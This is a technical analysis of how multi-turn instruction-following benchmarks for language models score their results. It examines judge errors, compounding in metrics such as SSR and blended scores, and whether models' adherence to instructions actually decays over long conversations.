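SEQUOR's error rates make it possible to estimate how far a measured score is from the true one. Let s be the true share of replies that satisfy a constraint, a the share of compliant replies that the judge accepts, and b the share of violating replies that it fails to reject. The measured share is then

m = a·s + b·(1 − s)

With a = 0.883 and b = 0.012, a model that never broke the constraint would score about 88%. True adherence of 90% would give a score of about 80% (0.883 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1), and true adherence of 70% would give about 62%. A real fall of 20 points would therefore appear as a fall of about 17, but the relative fall would hardly change, because the judge lowers both scores by nearly the same proportion.

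Judge errors matter more when a reply has to satisfy several constraints. If the errors are independent, a perfect model would score 0.883², or 78%, with two constraints and 0.883³, or 69%, with three. In SEQUOR's Add regime, where the user starts with one constraint and adds two more, a perfect model's score would therefore fall from 88% to 69%. Canaverde and colleagues measured an average fall roughly three times as large in this regime, so judge errors could explain only part of it. In the Single and Tuples regimes, the number of constraints stays the same, so errors at a constant rate can't produce a decline.

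### Whether the judge could cause a decline

These calculations assume that a and b are the same at every turn. That is questionable for SysBench, whose judge is given no earlier turns at turn 1 but four at turn 5. The extra text might make it miss something in the current reply, and earlier violations might make it more or less strict. Suppose the tested model's true adherence stays at 90%, but the share of compliant replies that the judge accepts falls from 88.3% at turn 1 to 80% at turn 5. The measured score would fall from about 80% to 72%.

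Qin and colleagues could have ruled this out by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's separately at each turn. The later replies in the parallel sessions could also be judged again without the history, since each user message in those sessions stands alone. Without such a test, judge errors may account for some of any decline in SysBench scores, and it is hard to say how much.

They can't fully explain declines in general, because scores also fall in Multi-IF, where programs check the replies, and in SEQUOR's Single regime, where the judge receives only the reply and one constraint. Without the conversation history, however, SEQUOR's judge couldn't apply a rule such as "don't recommend the same table twice". It also doesn't receive the user's question, so it can't check whether the reply answers it.

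Even when the judge doesn't see the conversation history, its error rate could vary by turn if the replies change. For example, if a model's replies grow longer during a conversation, the judge has more text in which to miss a forbidden word. SEQUOR's test of its judges can't detect this because it used only answers from single-turn conversations.

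## How the verdicts become a score

The verifier produces thousands of yes-or-no verdicts, one for each constraint on each reply, and the benchmark's developers have to combine them into a few numbers. Under some formulas, a model's score falls over successive turns even if its adherence never changes, which is easy to mistake for the model getting worse at following its instructions.

### Three scores from SysBench

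Qin and colleagues score single constraints, whole replies and whole sessions. Take m sessions of T turns each (500 and 5 in SysBench). The checklist for turn j of session i has c_ij constraints, and s_ijk is 1 if the reply satisfies constraint k and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the average share of constraints satisfied per reply:

CSR = (1/mT) Σ_i Σ_j [(1/c_ij) Σ_k s_ijk]

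A reply that satisfies one of two constraints earns half a point. CSR averages within each reply first, so a constraint on a short checklist carries more weight than one on a long checklist. If one reply breaks its only constraint and another satisfies all four of its constraints, CSR is 50%, even though the model satisfied four of the five constraints. The constraint-level pass rate in Xu and colleagues' COMPLEXIF counts every constraint equally and would give 80%.

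The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) gives no partial credit. Write y_ij for the product of all the s_ijk in a reply, which is 1 only if the reply satisfies its whole checklist. Then

ISR = (1/mT) Σ_i Σ_j y_ij

"Instruction" here means the user's message, so ISR is simply the share of replies without a violation.

The session stability rate (SSR) also takes the order of the replies into account:

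SSR = (1/mT) Σ_i Σ_n (y_i1 × y_i2 × … × y_in), with n running from 1 to T

The product in brackets is 1 only if every reply from turn 1 to turn n passes. For a single session, the sum therefore counts the correct replies before the first failure. Averaging the product over sessions instead gives the unbroken-run rate R_n, the share of sessions with no failure up to turn n, so

SSR = (R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4 + R_5) / 5

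GPT-4o had the highest SSR in the original results, 54.4%. Multiplying by five gives an average of 2.7 correct replies at the start of each session. The identity also shows that Qin and colleagues mistakenly printed the overall SSR again for the parallel sessions, where GPT-4o's R_1 to R_5 average 48.9%, not 54.4%.

The furniture shop example shows how the scores differ. Suppose a session has five turns, and at each turn the assistant must withhold the price and end with "Glad to help". Its only mistake is leaving out the closing phrase once.

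| Turn of the single miss | CSR | ISR | R_1 to R_5 | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 |

If the assistant also revealed the price at turn 2, CSR would drop to 0.8, while ISR and SSR would stay the same. SSR would stay at 0.2 even if every reply from turn 2 onwards broke both rules, because nothing after the first failure counts. SSR therefore suits a developer who considers a session spoiled once the assistant breaks a rule. It is less suitable for measuring persistence, since an assistant that slips at turn 2 but follows the rules for the rest of the session has persisted fairly well.

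### What a steady model would score

To separate decay from the arithmetic of the formula, it helps to work out what a model would score if it never got worse. Suppose each reply passes with the same probability p at every turn, independently of the other replies. ISR is then p, but

R_n = p^n

With p = 0.9, R_n falls from 90% at turn 1 to 59% at turn 5, although the model is equally good at both turns. R_n falls because a longer session has more chances for a first failure.

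GPT-4o's ISR is 76.4%. Putting p = 0.764 into the formula gives R_1 to R_5 of 76.4%, 58.4%, 44.6%, 34.1% and 26.0%, which average to a predicted SSR of 47.9%. The observed SSR is higher, at 54.4%, as expected if failures cluster in some sessions. Several failures in one session lower SSR little more than a single failure does, because SSR ignores everything after the first, and the other sessions are left with long unbroken runs. Suppose GPT-4o's pass rate at every turn were 93.3% in an easy half of the sessions and 59.5% in a hard half. Its ISR would then be 76.4% and its SSR 54.4%, the observed values.

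A model that does get worse can produce the same two numbers. If its accuracy fell evenly from 85.8% at turn 1 to 67.0% at turn 5, and failures were otherwise independent, ISR would again be 76.4% and SSR 54.4%. Decay moves failures toward the end of the session, where they lower SSR the least. So an SSR above the steady-model prediction isn't evidence against decay, and ISR and SSR together can't distinguish the two explanations.

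R_1 is the ordinary accuracy at turn 1, so the average accuracy over turns 2 to 5 is (5 × ISR − R_1) / 4. Comparing this average with R_1 shows whether the later replies were worse. The comparison avoids compounding over turns, but the later messages may still be harder than the first.

Qin and colleagues also fit a straight line to R_1 to R_5 and treat its slope as a measure of how performance degrades over the session. But a steady model, which doesn't degrade, would still lose 12.5 percentage points per turn at p = 0.764, close to GPT-4o's published slopes of 12.8 points for dependent sessions and 13.0 for parallel ones. The slope is also a poor way to compare models. Steady models would lose 4.4 points per turn at p = 0.95, 13.1 at p = 0.7 and 6.0 at p = 0.27, where R_n starts low and has little room to fall. This may be why Qwen2-7B, which has the lowest ISR of all 16 models, has the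 gentlest slope on parallel sessions.

### The blended score in Multi-IF

For each turn, He and colleagues calculate an instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual instructions the model followed, and a conversation-level accuracy, the share of conversations in which it followed all of them. Each comes in a strict and a loose version, and the published score is the plain average of the four:

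score = (I_strict + C_strict + I_loose + C_loose) / 4

Half of this score gives partial credit. The conversation-level half doesn't, so it falls as the user adds instructions, even if the model remains just as likely to follow each one. Suppose the model follows each instruction with probability 0.9 at every turn, the strict and loose checks agree, and the number of instructions in force increases from one to three.

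| Turn | Instructions in force | Instruction-level | Conversation-level | Blended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.815 |

The blended score falls by 8.5 points without any decay. Multi-IF's first prompts have one to three instructions, which changes the numbers slightly. For a conversation that starts with two instructions and ends with four, the score would fall from 0.855 to 0.778.

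The size of this effect depends on how one reads the rule that the model must follow "every instruction, from the first user turn to the current turn". This could mean that the current reply must satisfy all the instructions so far, as in the table. It could also mean that each earlier reply must have satisfied the instructions in force when the model wrote it, which would make the conversation-level score a kind of R_n. By turn 3, the model would then have to pass six checks, one on the first reply, two on the second and three on the third. If failures are independent, conversation-level accuracy would be 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the blended score would fall by 18 points instead of 8.5.

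*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, avoids this ambiguity by reporting accuracy at each turn separately from the share of conversations in which every turn satisfies all the constraints that apply to it.

Assuming that instructions fail independently probably exaggerates the fall in Multi-IF scores, whichever definition applies. Failures often coincide, for instance when a model refuses a request and breaks several instructions in one reply. If all failures coincided, the steady model in the table would break every instruction in 10% of replies and follow every instruction in the rest, so its blended score would stay at 0.9. If failures overlapped only partly, its score at turn 3 would lie between 0.815 and 0.9. If a score falls further than the independent calculation predicts, the fall is therefore hard to attribute to compounding alone, but it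 could occur because the new instructions are harder or interfere with the old ones.

### Following one instruction from turn to turn

He and colleagues have another pair of measures that avoids compounding, because it follows each instruction separately. The instruction forgetting ratio, f, is the share of instructions followed in the previous turn that the model no longer follows. The error correction ratio, c, is the share of instructions it previously broke that it now follows. If a_t is the share of existing instructions followed at turn t, then at the next turn

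a_{t+1} = a_t × (1 − f) + (1 − a_t) × c

The forgetting ratio doesn't directly measure forgetting. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently from turn to turn, would break 10% of the instructions it had just followed, so f would be 10%. It would also follow 90% of those it had just broken, so c would be 90%, and its overall rate of following instructions would stay at 90%.

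Real models correct far fewer of their mistakes, partly because a reply in Multi-IF often reuses the previous one. Multi-IF reports a correction ratio of around 25% for o1-preview and o1-mini, which scored highest on this measure. At that rate, a model could keep following 90% of its instructions only if its forgetting ratio, f, were no higher than about 2.8%. So a forgetting ratio means little without the correction ratio and the current level of adherence.

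### Scoring each turn or only the last reply

Canaverde and colleagues use a single main measure in SEQUOR, per-turn accuracy. At turn t it is the share of conversations whose reply satisfies every constraint then in force:

A_t = (1/m) Σ_i y_it

This is ISR computed separately for each turn. Earlier failures don't count against later replies, so a model that fails at turn 2 and recovers at turn 3 gets full credit for turn 3.

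The meaning of a fall in A_t depends on the regime. In Single, one constraint applies throughout, so a steady model would produce a flat line. In Tuples, three constraints apply from turn 1, so the line would also be flat, but lower. If the model follows each constraint 90% of the time and failures are independent, A_t is 0.9³, or 72.9%. Tuples can therefore show decay, but it magnifies the drop. A fall from 90% to 80% per constraint would lower A_t from 72.9% to 51.2%, more than twice as many points as in Single. The larger drop would therefore not show that having three constraints makes a model's adherence decay faster.

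In Add, the steady model would drop from 90% to 81% and then to 72.9% as the user added constraints. Comparing turn 1 with turn 50 in Add therefore mixes decay with compounding. Turns 21 to 50 allow a cleaner comparison because all three constraints are in force in both versions.

Partial credit is another way to keep compounding out of a per-turn score. Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*, built conversations of up to 20 turns about images, with up to six standing instructions that the user adds between questions. They score each reply by the share of instructions given so far that it follows, which they call programmatic instruction following (PIF):

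PIF = instructions followed in this reply / instructions given so far

A model that followed each instruction 90% of the time would have an average PIF of 0.9 whether it had one instruction or six. But if PIF falls, the cause may still be that the model has more instructions, which could make each one harder to follow, rather than that the conversation is longer.

Epstein and colleagues also sample N replies to the same message and count the message only if at least K of them follow all the instructions. This PIF-N-K score measures how consistent a model is across repeated replies to one turn, not how well it persists over many turns. It is also very strict. With six instructions and 90% adherence to each, one reply would be perfect 53% of the time, and all four replies only 8% of the time. In their results, GPT-4o averaged a PIF of 0.647 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.473, yet both scored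 11% when all four replies had to be perfect.

COMPLEXIF, by Xu and colleagues, has only one reply to score per conversation. For a conversation x, a final reply r and k constraints with verdicts v_1 to v_k,

pass(x, r) = v_1(x, r) × v_2(x, r) × … × v_k(x, r)

The task-level pass rate is the average over all tasks. A model gets no credit for satisfying five requirements out of six, and how it would have behaved at earlier turns doesn't affect its score. On the furniture shop's five turns, scoring only the last reply would reverse the SSR order, because the assistant that slipped at turn 2 would pass and the one that slipped at turn 5 would fail.

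Results from COMPLEXIF also suggest that assuming independence overstates how quickly pass rates fall as constraints are added. Xu and colleagues found that most models keep about a third of their pass rate when going from one constraint to three, including one model that starts at 16% and another that starts at 41%. If failures were independent and all constraints equally hard, the model at 41% would keep 17% of its rate and the model at 16% less than 3%. Part of the difference probably comes from COMPLEXIF's solvability filter, which favours easier combinations. Models may also tend to fail several constraints on the same tasks.

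### How long a model lasts in EvolIF

EvolIF has no fixed number of turns, so Jia and colleagues mostly measure how far a model gets before three failures in a row end the dialogue. The table uses the earlier example of a dialogue with four passes, two failures, one pass and three failures, and assumes that each failed reply still satisfies half its constraints.

| Measure | How it works | This dialogue | GPT-5's average |
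|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance, length | Turns until the dialogue ends | 10 | 19.32 |
| Endurance, accuracy | Share of constraints satisfied, added up over all turns | 7.5 | 17.11 |
| Endurance, success | Turns with every constraint satisfied | 5 | 14.09 |
| Endurance, longest run | Most successful turns in a row | 4 | 8.80 |
| Recovery | Share of failures followed by a success, where another turn follows | 1 of 4 | 29.1% |
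| Stability | Share of successful turns in each dialogue, averaged over dialogues | 50% | 66.4% |

The longest run can start anywhere in the dialogue, whereas SSR counts only a run that starts at turn 1. A chance early mistake therefore lowers the longest run less than it lowers SSR, but a long dialogue gives more chances for a long run.

Stability (called robustness in the 2025 preprint by Jia and colleagues) weights every dialogue equally, whereas EvolIF's version of ISR weights every turn equally, so long dialogues count for more in ISR. This explains why GPT-5 has an ISR of 72.9% (14.09 divided by 19.32) but a stability of 66.4%. Stability also has a ceiling below 100%, because a dialogue of N turns that ends by the rule must contain at least three failures. Its best possible score is therefore (N − 3)/N, or 70% for ten turns.

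The steady model provides a useful comparison here too. If each turn succeeds independently with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the expected number of turns until three failures in a row is

(1 − q³) / (p × q³)

With GPT-5's ISR of 72.9%, the formula gives about 68 turns, or about 36 if every dialogue stops at turn 50, but GPT-5 lasted 19.3. For Mistral-Large-3, the formula gives about 14 turns, but the observed average was 7.9. Failures evidently come in streaks, which is consistent with the recovery figure. After a failed turn, GPT-5 succeeded on the next one far less often than its 72.9% average.

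Decay may cause these streaks, but so can a constraint that is too hard for the model. The constraint remains in force while the topic continues, so a model that can't use a keyword exactly seven times will fail at turn 3 and probably again at turns 4 and 5. The dialogue then ends early, even if the model retained the constraint throughout.

The results also depend on the patience setting. At a patience of 1, the dialogue ends at the first failure, so its length is an uncapped version of the opening run in SysBench. GPT-5's accuracy endurance is 7.03 at this setting, 11.19 at a patience of 2 and 17.11 at the default of 3. Its lead over Llama-4-Maverick on this measure grows from 5.0 to 11.9. The ranking barely changes, but GPT-5's score of 17 turns depends on the particular simulated user as well as on the model.

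### Which scores can show decay

A score can isolate decay only if a model that doesn't decay would get the same value at every turn. Per-turn accuracy meets this condition if the number of constraints and the difficulty of the requests stay constant. SysBench's existing verdicts could give a similar score if y_ij were averaged over the sessions separately for each turn. However, its checklists vary from turn to turn, so the average would also need to be adjusted for the number and difficulty of the constraints.

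| Score | Result for a steady model | What it can show about decay |
|---|---|---|
| CSR and ISR, Qin and colleagues | Constant apart from differences between checklists | Nothing as a single average over five turns; decay could show if split by turn |
| R_n, its slope and SSR, Qin and colleagues | R_n falls as p^n | Decay mixed with compounding over turns |
| Blended score, He and colleagues | Falls as instructions accumulate | Decay mixed with compounding over instructions |
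| Per-turn accuracy in Single and Tuples, Canaverde and colleagues | Flat | Decay, magnified in Tuples |
| Per-turn accuracy in Add, Canaverde and colleagues | Falls with each added constraint | Decay only between additions or after the last one |
| PIF by turn, Epstein and colleagues | Flat | Decay, possibly mixed with interference between instructions |
| Task-level pass rate, Xu and colleagues | Same at any length if the constraints are equally many and equally hard | An effect of length, but only by comparing different conversations |
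| Endurance, Jia and colleagues | Depends on p and the patience setting | Decay mixed with general ability and streaks of failures |

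## How scores change with the number of turns

Scores in SysBench, Multi-IF and SEQUOR fall as conversations go on. In SysBench and Multi-IF, the scoring method would cause part of this fall even if a model were equally good at every turn. Once that part is removed, the evidence that models get worse is weak over three to five turns and much stronger over fifty.

### Five turns under a system message

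Qin and colleagues tested 16 models on SysBench, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the dependent sessions, where later messages build on earlier ones, GPT-4o's unbroken-run rates R_1 to R_5 were 84.8%, 68.5%, 53.1%, 43.3% and 33.7%. By the end, it had broken at least one rule in two sessions out of three. To remove the compounding from these figures, divide each rate by the one before:

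h_n = R_n / R_{n−1}, with R_0 = 1

h_n is the share of sessions passing turn n among those with no earlier failure. If a model is equally likely to pass each turn and its failures are independent, h_n is the same at every turn.

| Model and session type | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | h_4 | h_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dependent | 85% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, parallel | 78% | 78% | 77% | 72% | 79% |
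| Qwen2.5-72B, dependent | 79% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, parallel | 69% | 75% | 69% | 65% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V2, dependent | 78% | 73% | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V2, parallel | 69% | 64% | 69% | 59% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, dependent | 70% | 69% | 66% | 69% | 80% |

GPT-4o's pass rate stays close to 80% after the first turn, so most of the fall in its R_n comes from compounding. Qwen2.5-72B, however, gets worse in the dependent sessions. It passed all of the first four turns in 99 of the 356 sessions, and passed turn 5 in 58 of those 99 (59%). The sampling error on that share is about five points, too small to explain the fall from 79%. DeepSeek-V2 declines more, while Llama 3.1 70B shows no decline.

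Performance declines much less in the parallel sessions, where each message stands alone. There are only 144 parallel sessions, and Qwen2.5-72B had 33 unbroken runs left before turn 5, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed. Still, the larger decline in the dependent sessions suggests that their later messages are harder or that models have trouble using the earlier turns.

The opening messages differ in difficulty. All 16 models did better on the first message of dependent sessions than on the first message of parallel sessions, though neither type has any history at turn 1. Qin and colleagues also suggest that dependent sessions open with simpler requests. An easy opening could explain a drop from turn 1 to turn 2, but not why Qwen2.5-72B kept declining until turn 5, unless the messages also kept getting harder.

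The h_n figures have their own weakness, because they exclude every session in which the model has already failed, and the remaining sessions are probably easier. The steady model in the earlier example passes 93.3% of turns in an easy half of the sessions and 59.5% in a hard half. Its h_n would rise from 76% at turn 1 to 89% at turn 5, because easy sessions would make up a growing share of those without a failure. GPT-4o's nearly flat figures could therefore hide some decay.

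The average accuracy over turns 2 to 5, which can be calculated from ISR and R_1, doesn't have this problem because it covers every session. GPT-4o averages 74.8% on these turns, compared with 82.8% at turn 1. All 16 models did worse on the later turns, by 3 points for GPT-4-Turbo, 12 for Qwen2.5-72B and 29 for ERNIE-4. So the later replies were worse, but the later messages may also have been harder.

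Misaligned messages, which conflict with the system message, could account for only a small part of the difference. Qwen2.5-72B satisfied the whole checklist for 68.9% of the aligned messages and 56.5% of the misaligned ones. If all 549 misaligned messages came after turn 1, they would make up 27% of the later messages and lower Qwen2.5-72B's later accuracy by about 3 of the 12 points, assuming the gap between the two kinds of message is the same at every turn. The same calculation gives about 2 of the 8 points for GPT-4o, which scored 77.8% on aligned messages and 71.4% on misaligned ones. GPT-4-Turbo did equally well on both kinds, and GPT-3.5 was the only model that did better on misaligned messages (47.7% against 41.9%). The effect of other differences between messages, such as the switch to English at turn 5 of session 231, is harder to bound.

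### Three turns with more instructions each time

All 14 models that He et al. tested on Multi-IF scored lower at turn 2 than at turn 1, and lower still at turn 3. Averaged over the eight languages, the drop from turn 1 to turn 3 ranged from 14.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 25.7 for Mistral Large 2.

A model that is equally likely to follow an instruction at any turn would still lose points here, because the user adds an instruction at each turn. The table gives the score such a model would reach at turn 3 if it matched the real model's score at turn 1 and its failures on different instructions were independent. The ranges cover conversations that start with one or two instructions. The last two columns each use one of the two possible definitions of conversation-level accuracy.

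| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Steady model at turn 3, current reply only | Steady model at turn 3, earlier replies too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.877 | 0.783 | 0.707 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.62–0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.631 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.805 | 0.669 | 0.548 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.54–0.57 |
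| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.688 | 0.615 | 0.542 | 0.51–0.57 | 0.40–0.44 |
| o1-preview, English only | 0.856 | 0.834 | 0.773 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.62–0.65 |

The evidence for decay in Multi-IF depends on whether earlier replies count toward the score. If only the current reply counts, GPT-4o ended 9 to 13 points below the steady model and Mistral Large 2 ended 12 to 16 below, while Llama 3.1 8B lost about as much as expected. If earlier replies count too, none of the models fell further than a steady one would.

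Even the shortfall under the first definition may not be decay, because the added instructions could be harder than those in the original prompts or could interfere with them. On the other hand, if failures coincide, the steady model's score would be higher and the shortfall larger.

To their surprise, He and colleagues found that models generally dropped a larger share of previously followed instructions between turns 1 and 2 than between turns 2 and 3. One possible reason is that the instructions still followed at turn 2 are the easier ones to keep. Another is that models start announcing a revised version only at turn 2, and under the strict check this announcement breaks any instruction about capitals or commas.

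The gaps between languages grow quickly. From turn 1 to turn 3, o1-preview's score fell from 0.856 to 0.773 in English and from 0.835 to 0.531 in Russian. Most of its loss in Russian came at turn 2, when its score fell to 0.633. Over the same three turns, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.874 to 0.701 in English and from 0.789 to 0.501 in Russian. He and colleagues suspect that the models had too little Russian training data, but this should have lowered the scores at turn 1 as well. They also found especially high error rates in Russian and Chinese for instructions about how a reply should start or end, so the added instructions, or the programs that check them, may cause part of the Russian decline.

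The Russian results also lower the averages over all languages. In English alone, o1-preview's score at turn 3 was within the range for a steady model under the first definition.

### Fifty turns with a constant instruction

The Single regime of SEQUOR gives better evidence of decay because one constraint applies throughout the conversation, so accuracy would stay flat if a model followed it equally well at every turn. Canaverde and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested were less accurate at turn 50 than at turn 1.

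| Model | Change from turn 1 to turn 50, in points | Average conversation length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | −4.5 | 25,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −10.5 | 34,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | −12.5 | 42,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −15.0 | 36,000 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −16.0 | 39,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.0 | 28,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −34.0 | 31,000 |
| GPT-oss-20B | −34.5 | 61,000 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −35.5 | 95,000 |
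| Gemma 3 27B | −40.0 | 31,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −54.5 | 27,000 |
| Average | −26.1 | 41,000 |

Canaverde and colleagues give these changes as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points. Every model's figure is a multiple of 0.5, and one conversation out of 200 changes the accuracy at a given turn by 0.5 points. Relative drops would rarely all be multiples of 0.5. Their abstract reports "drops exceeding 11%" for a single constraint, which matches neither the average drop of 26.1 points nor the two smallest drops.

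Errors by the judging model probably make the average fall look slightly smaller than it is. With the error rates that Canaverde and colleagues measured, a true fall of 30 points would appear as 26, assuming the rates are the same at every turn. Chance matters more for individual models, where the sampling error on a difference between two turns is around three or four points. GLM-4.7-Flash may therefore not have declined at all, although Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, probably did.

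Part of the decline for the GPT-oss models may come from truncation. When a conversation exceeds the context window, SEQUOR cuts the oldest text, which includes the constraint. GPT-oss-120B's conversations averaged 95,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 50,000, so some probably exceeded a 128,000-token window. Truncation can hardly explain the results for the Gemma 3 models, whose conversations were among the shortest. Gemma 3 4B had the second-shortest conversations and the largest drop.

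Model size does not explain the differences either. Qwen3-4B lost 12.5 points, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B lost 40. Within the Qwen3 family, the drops were nearly the same from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Training seems to matter more here than size, although a model that starts with low accuracy also cannot drop as far.

Robinette and colleagues likewise keep one instruction constant in VerIFY, but they supply the earlier replies. They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, all older open models, mainly at 10, 25 and 50 turns. Gemma 2 27B followed style instructions, such as replying in bullet points, less often as the conversations got longer.

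In VerIFY, the effect of conversation length depends heavily on whether the earlier replies supplied to the model followed the instruction. All four models did best when every earlier reply followed it, and much worse when none did. Robinette and colleagues found that this difference mattered more in longer conversations.

At the same number of turns, every model except Gemma 7B did better when the filler was everyday dialogue than when it was trivia questions. Robinette and colleagues consider a likely reason to be that the dialogue version is shorter, with about 40% fewer tokens at 50 turns. So the number of turns alone doesn't fully measure length. Even the longest VerIFY conversations average fewer than 5,000 tokens, so adherence can fall well before a conversation nears the limit of a modern context window.

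### Scores of recent models

SEQUOR mostly tests small and medium-sized open models. The main results for stronger models from 2025 and 2026 come from EvolIF and COMPLEXIF, whose scores are harder to interpret than accuracy in the Single regime.

Jia and colleagues tested ten models on EvolIF, where a dialogue ends after three failed turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted longest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, and the other eight were far behind.

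| Model | Average turns before the dialogue ends | Share of all turns with every constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 69.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 10.2 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0 | 57.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 9.5 | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 53.5% |
| Seed-1.6 | 8.2 | 51.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 48.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 49.7% |

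The stopping rule turns moderate differences in accuracy into large differences in dialogue length. GPT-5 satisfied every constraint about one and a half times as often as Mistral Large 3, but its dialogues lasted two and a half times as long.

Jia and colleagues report that the models' accuracy fell most steeply at around turns 5 and 12, which they attribute to accumulated constraints and complicated changes of topic. The shared timing supports this explanation because all the models receive the same scripts. If each model were gradually losing track of its instructions, the steepest drops would be unlikely to come at the same turns. However, the drop at turn 12 is hard to compare between models because eight of the ten had dialogues that averaged fewer than 12 turns. Only their more successful dialogues would have lasted that long.

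Xu and colleagues tested 14 newer models on COMPLEXIF. The table shows, for eight of them, the share of tasks in which the final reply satisfied every constraint. For tone, persona and similar requirements, the figures are averages over three judges.

| Model | Tasks checked by program | Tasks on tone, persona and similar requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 70.9% |
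| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 55.4% |

The proprietary models had an advantage in this comparison because Xu and colleagues ran them with thinking on and most of the open models with it off. Thinking lets a model reason at length before it replies. In a separate experiment, it raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the program-checked tasks. That is higher than Claude Opus 4.6 scored in the main test, although the sampling settings differed.

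These scores are well below the maximum, but they don't show that the models stopped following earlier instructions as the conversation continued. A model that puts a keyword in the wrong position in a later turn might have made the same mistake at turn 1.

### No effect between four and ten turns

Xu and colleagues looked for an effect of conversation length on scores in the program-checked tasks, which have nearly equal numbers of conversations at each length from 4 to 10 turns. They calculated the share of the 14 models that solved each task and fitted a line to these shares against the number of turns. The share rose by 0.53 percentage points per additional turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the slope wasn't distinguishable from zero. Separate lines for tasks with one, two and three constraints were also close to flat.

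Xu and colleagues then checked whether models satisfied older constraints less often. Models satisfied constraints from the opening message about as often as those the user stated just before the final reply. Individual models and types of constraint showed no consistent decline with age either. The first constraint always comes in the opening message, so its age increases with the length of the conversation, but they also found no consistent decline when they looked only at constraints from later turns. They conclude that the difficulty is satisfying several constraints at once rather than remembering them.

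This conflicts with SEQUOR less than it seems to. SEQUOR's average fall of 26 points over 49 further turns is about half a point per turn if spread evenly, or roughly 3 points from turn 4 to turn 10. The 95% confidence interval for COMPLEXIF's slope runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points per turn, which narrowly excludes a loss of half a point but includes Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's loss of about 0.2.

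Percentage points are also a poor unit for comparing the two benchmarks, because models solve only 26% of these COMPLEXIF tasks on average. If accuracy in SEQUOR started between 80% and 90%, a fall of 26 points would be about 30% of the starting level. The same relative decline in COMPLEXIF would be less than 0.2 points per turn, or about 1 point between turns 4 and 10, which Xu and colleagues could not have detected with their data.

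COMPLEXIF is also less sensitive to forgetting because many of its tasks are very hard. All 14 models failed the same 421 of the 1,168 tasks in the analysis. On those tasks, a model that forgot a constraint would get the same score as one that remembered it but couldn't satisfy it. SEQUOR's constraints, such as "Communicate completely in Dutch", are usually easier to satisfy than COMPLEXIF's when they have just been given, so scores have more room to fall.

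The solvability filter could also hide an effect of length. If longer conversations make some tasks too hard for the model used for filtering, the filter removes those tasks, and the long conversations left in the benchmark are easier than an unfiltered set would be.

Models may also lose some adherence before turn 4, where these tasks begin. Xu and colleagues took their constraints from IFBench and ran seven open models on its single-turn prompts. On average, the models satisfied every instruction in 39% of those prompts. The same models passed 30% of COMPLEXIF tasks with one constraint, stated at turn 1. The two sets have different requests and a different mix of constraints, so the gap doesn't measure decay. But it is what one would expect if much of the loss occurred in the first few turns and adherence then stayed level until turn 10.

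The source of the earlier replies is probably another reason for the difference. In SEQUOR, models continue from their own replies, including any mistakes. COMPLEXIF supplies replies from strong models, which are likely to follow the constraints more often than a weak model's own replies would. VerIFY's results suggest that such examples help considerably.

The final message can also make the task easier. In the printed COMPLEXIF task about a poem, each message after the first asks for a revision of the same poem, and the supplied replies follow the rules. The tested model can therefore satisfy the old constraints partly by keeping the existing text, as in Multi-IF. Each SEQUOR question requires a new answer, so the model has to apply the constraint again.

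Differences in model strength are a less convincing explanation. COMPLEXIF includes stronger models than SEQUOR does, but it also includes Qwen3.5 4B and GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS 120B lost 35.5 points in SEQUOR's Single regime, though its context window limit may be partly responsible. The checking method probably doesn't explain the difference either, because neither COMPLEXIF's programs nor SEQUOR's judge receives the conversation.

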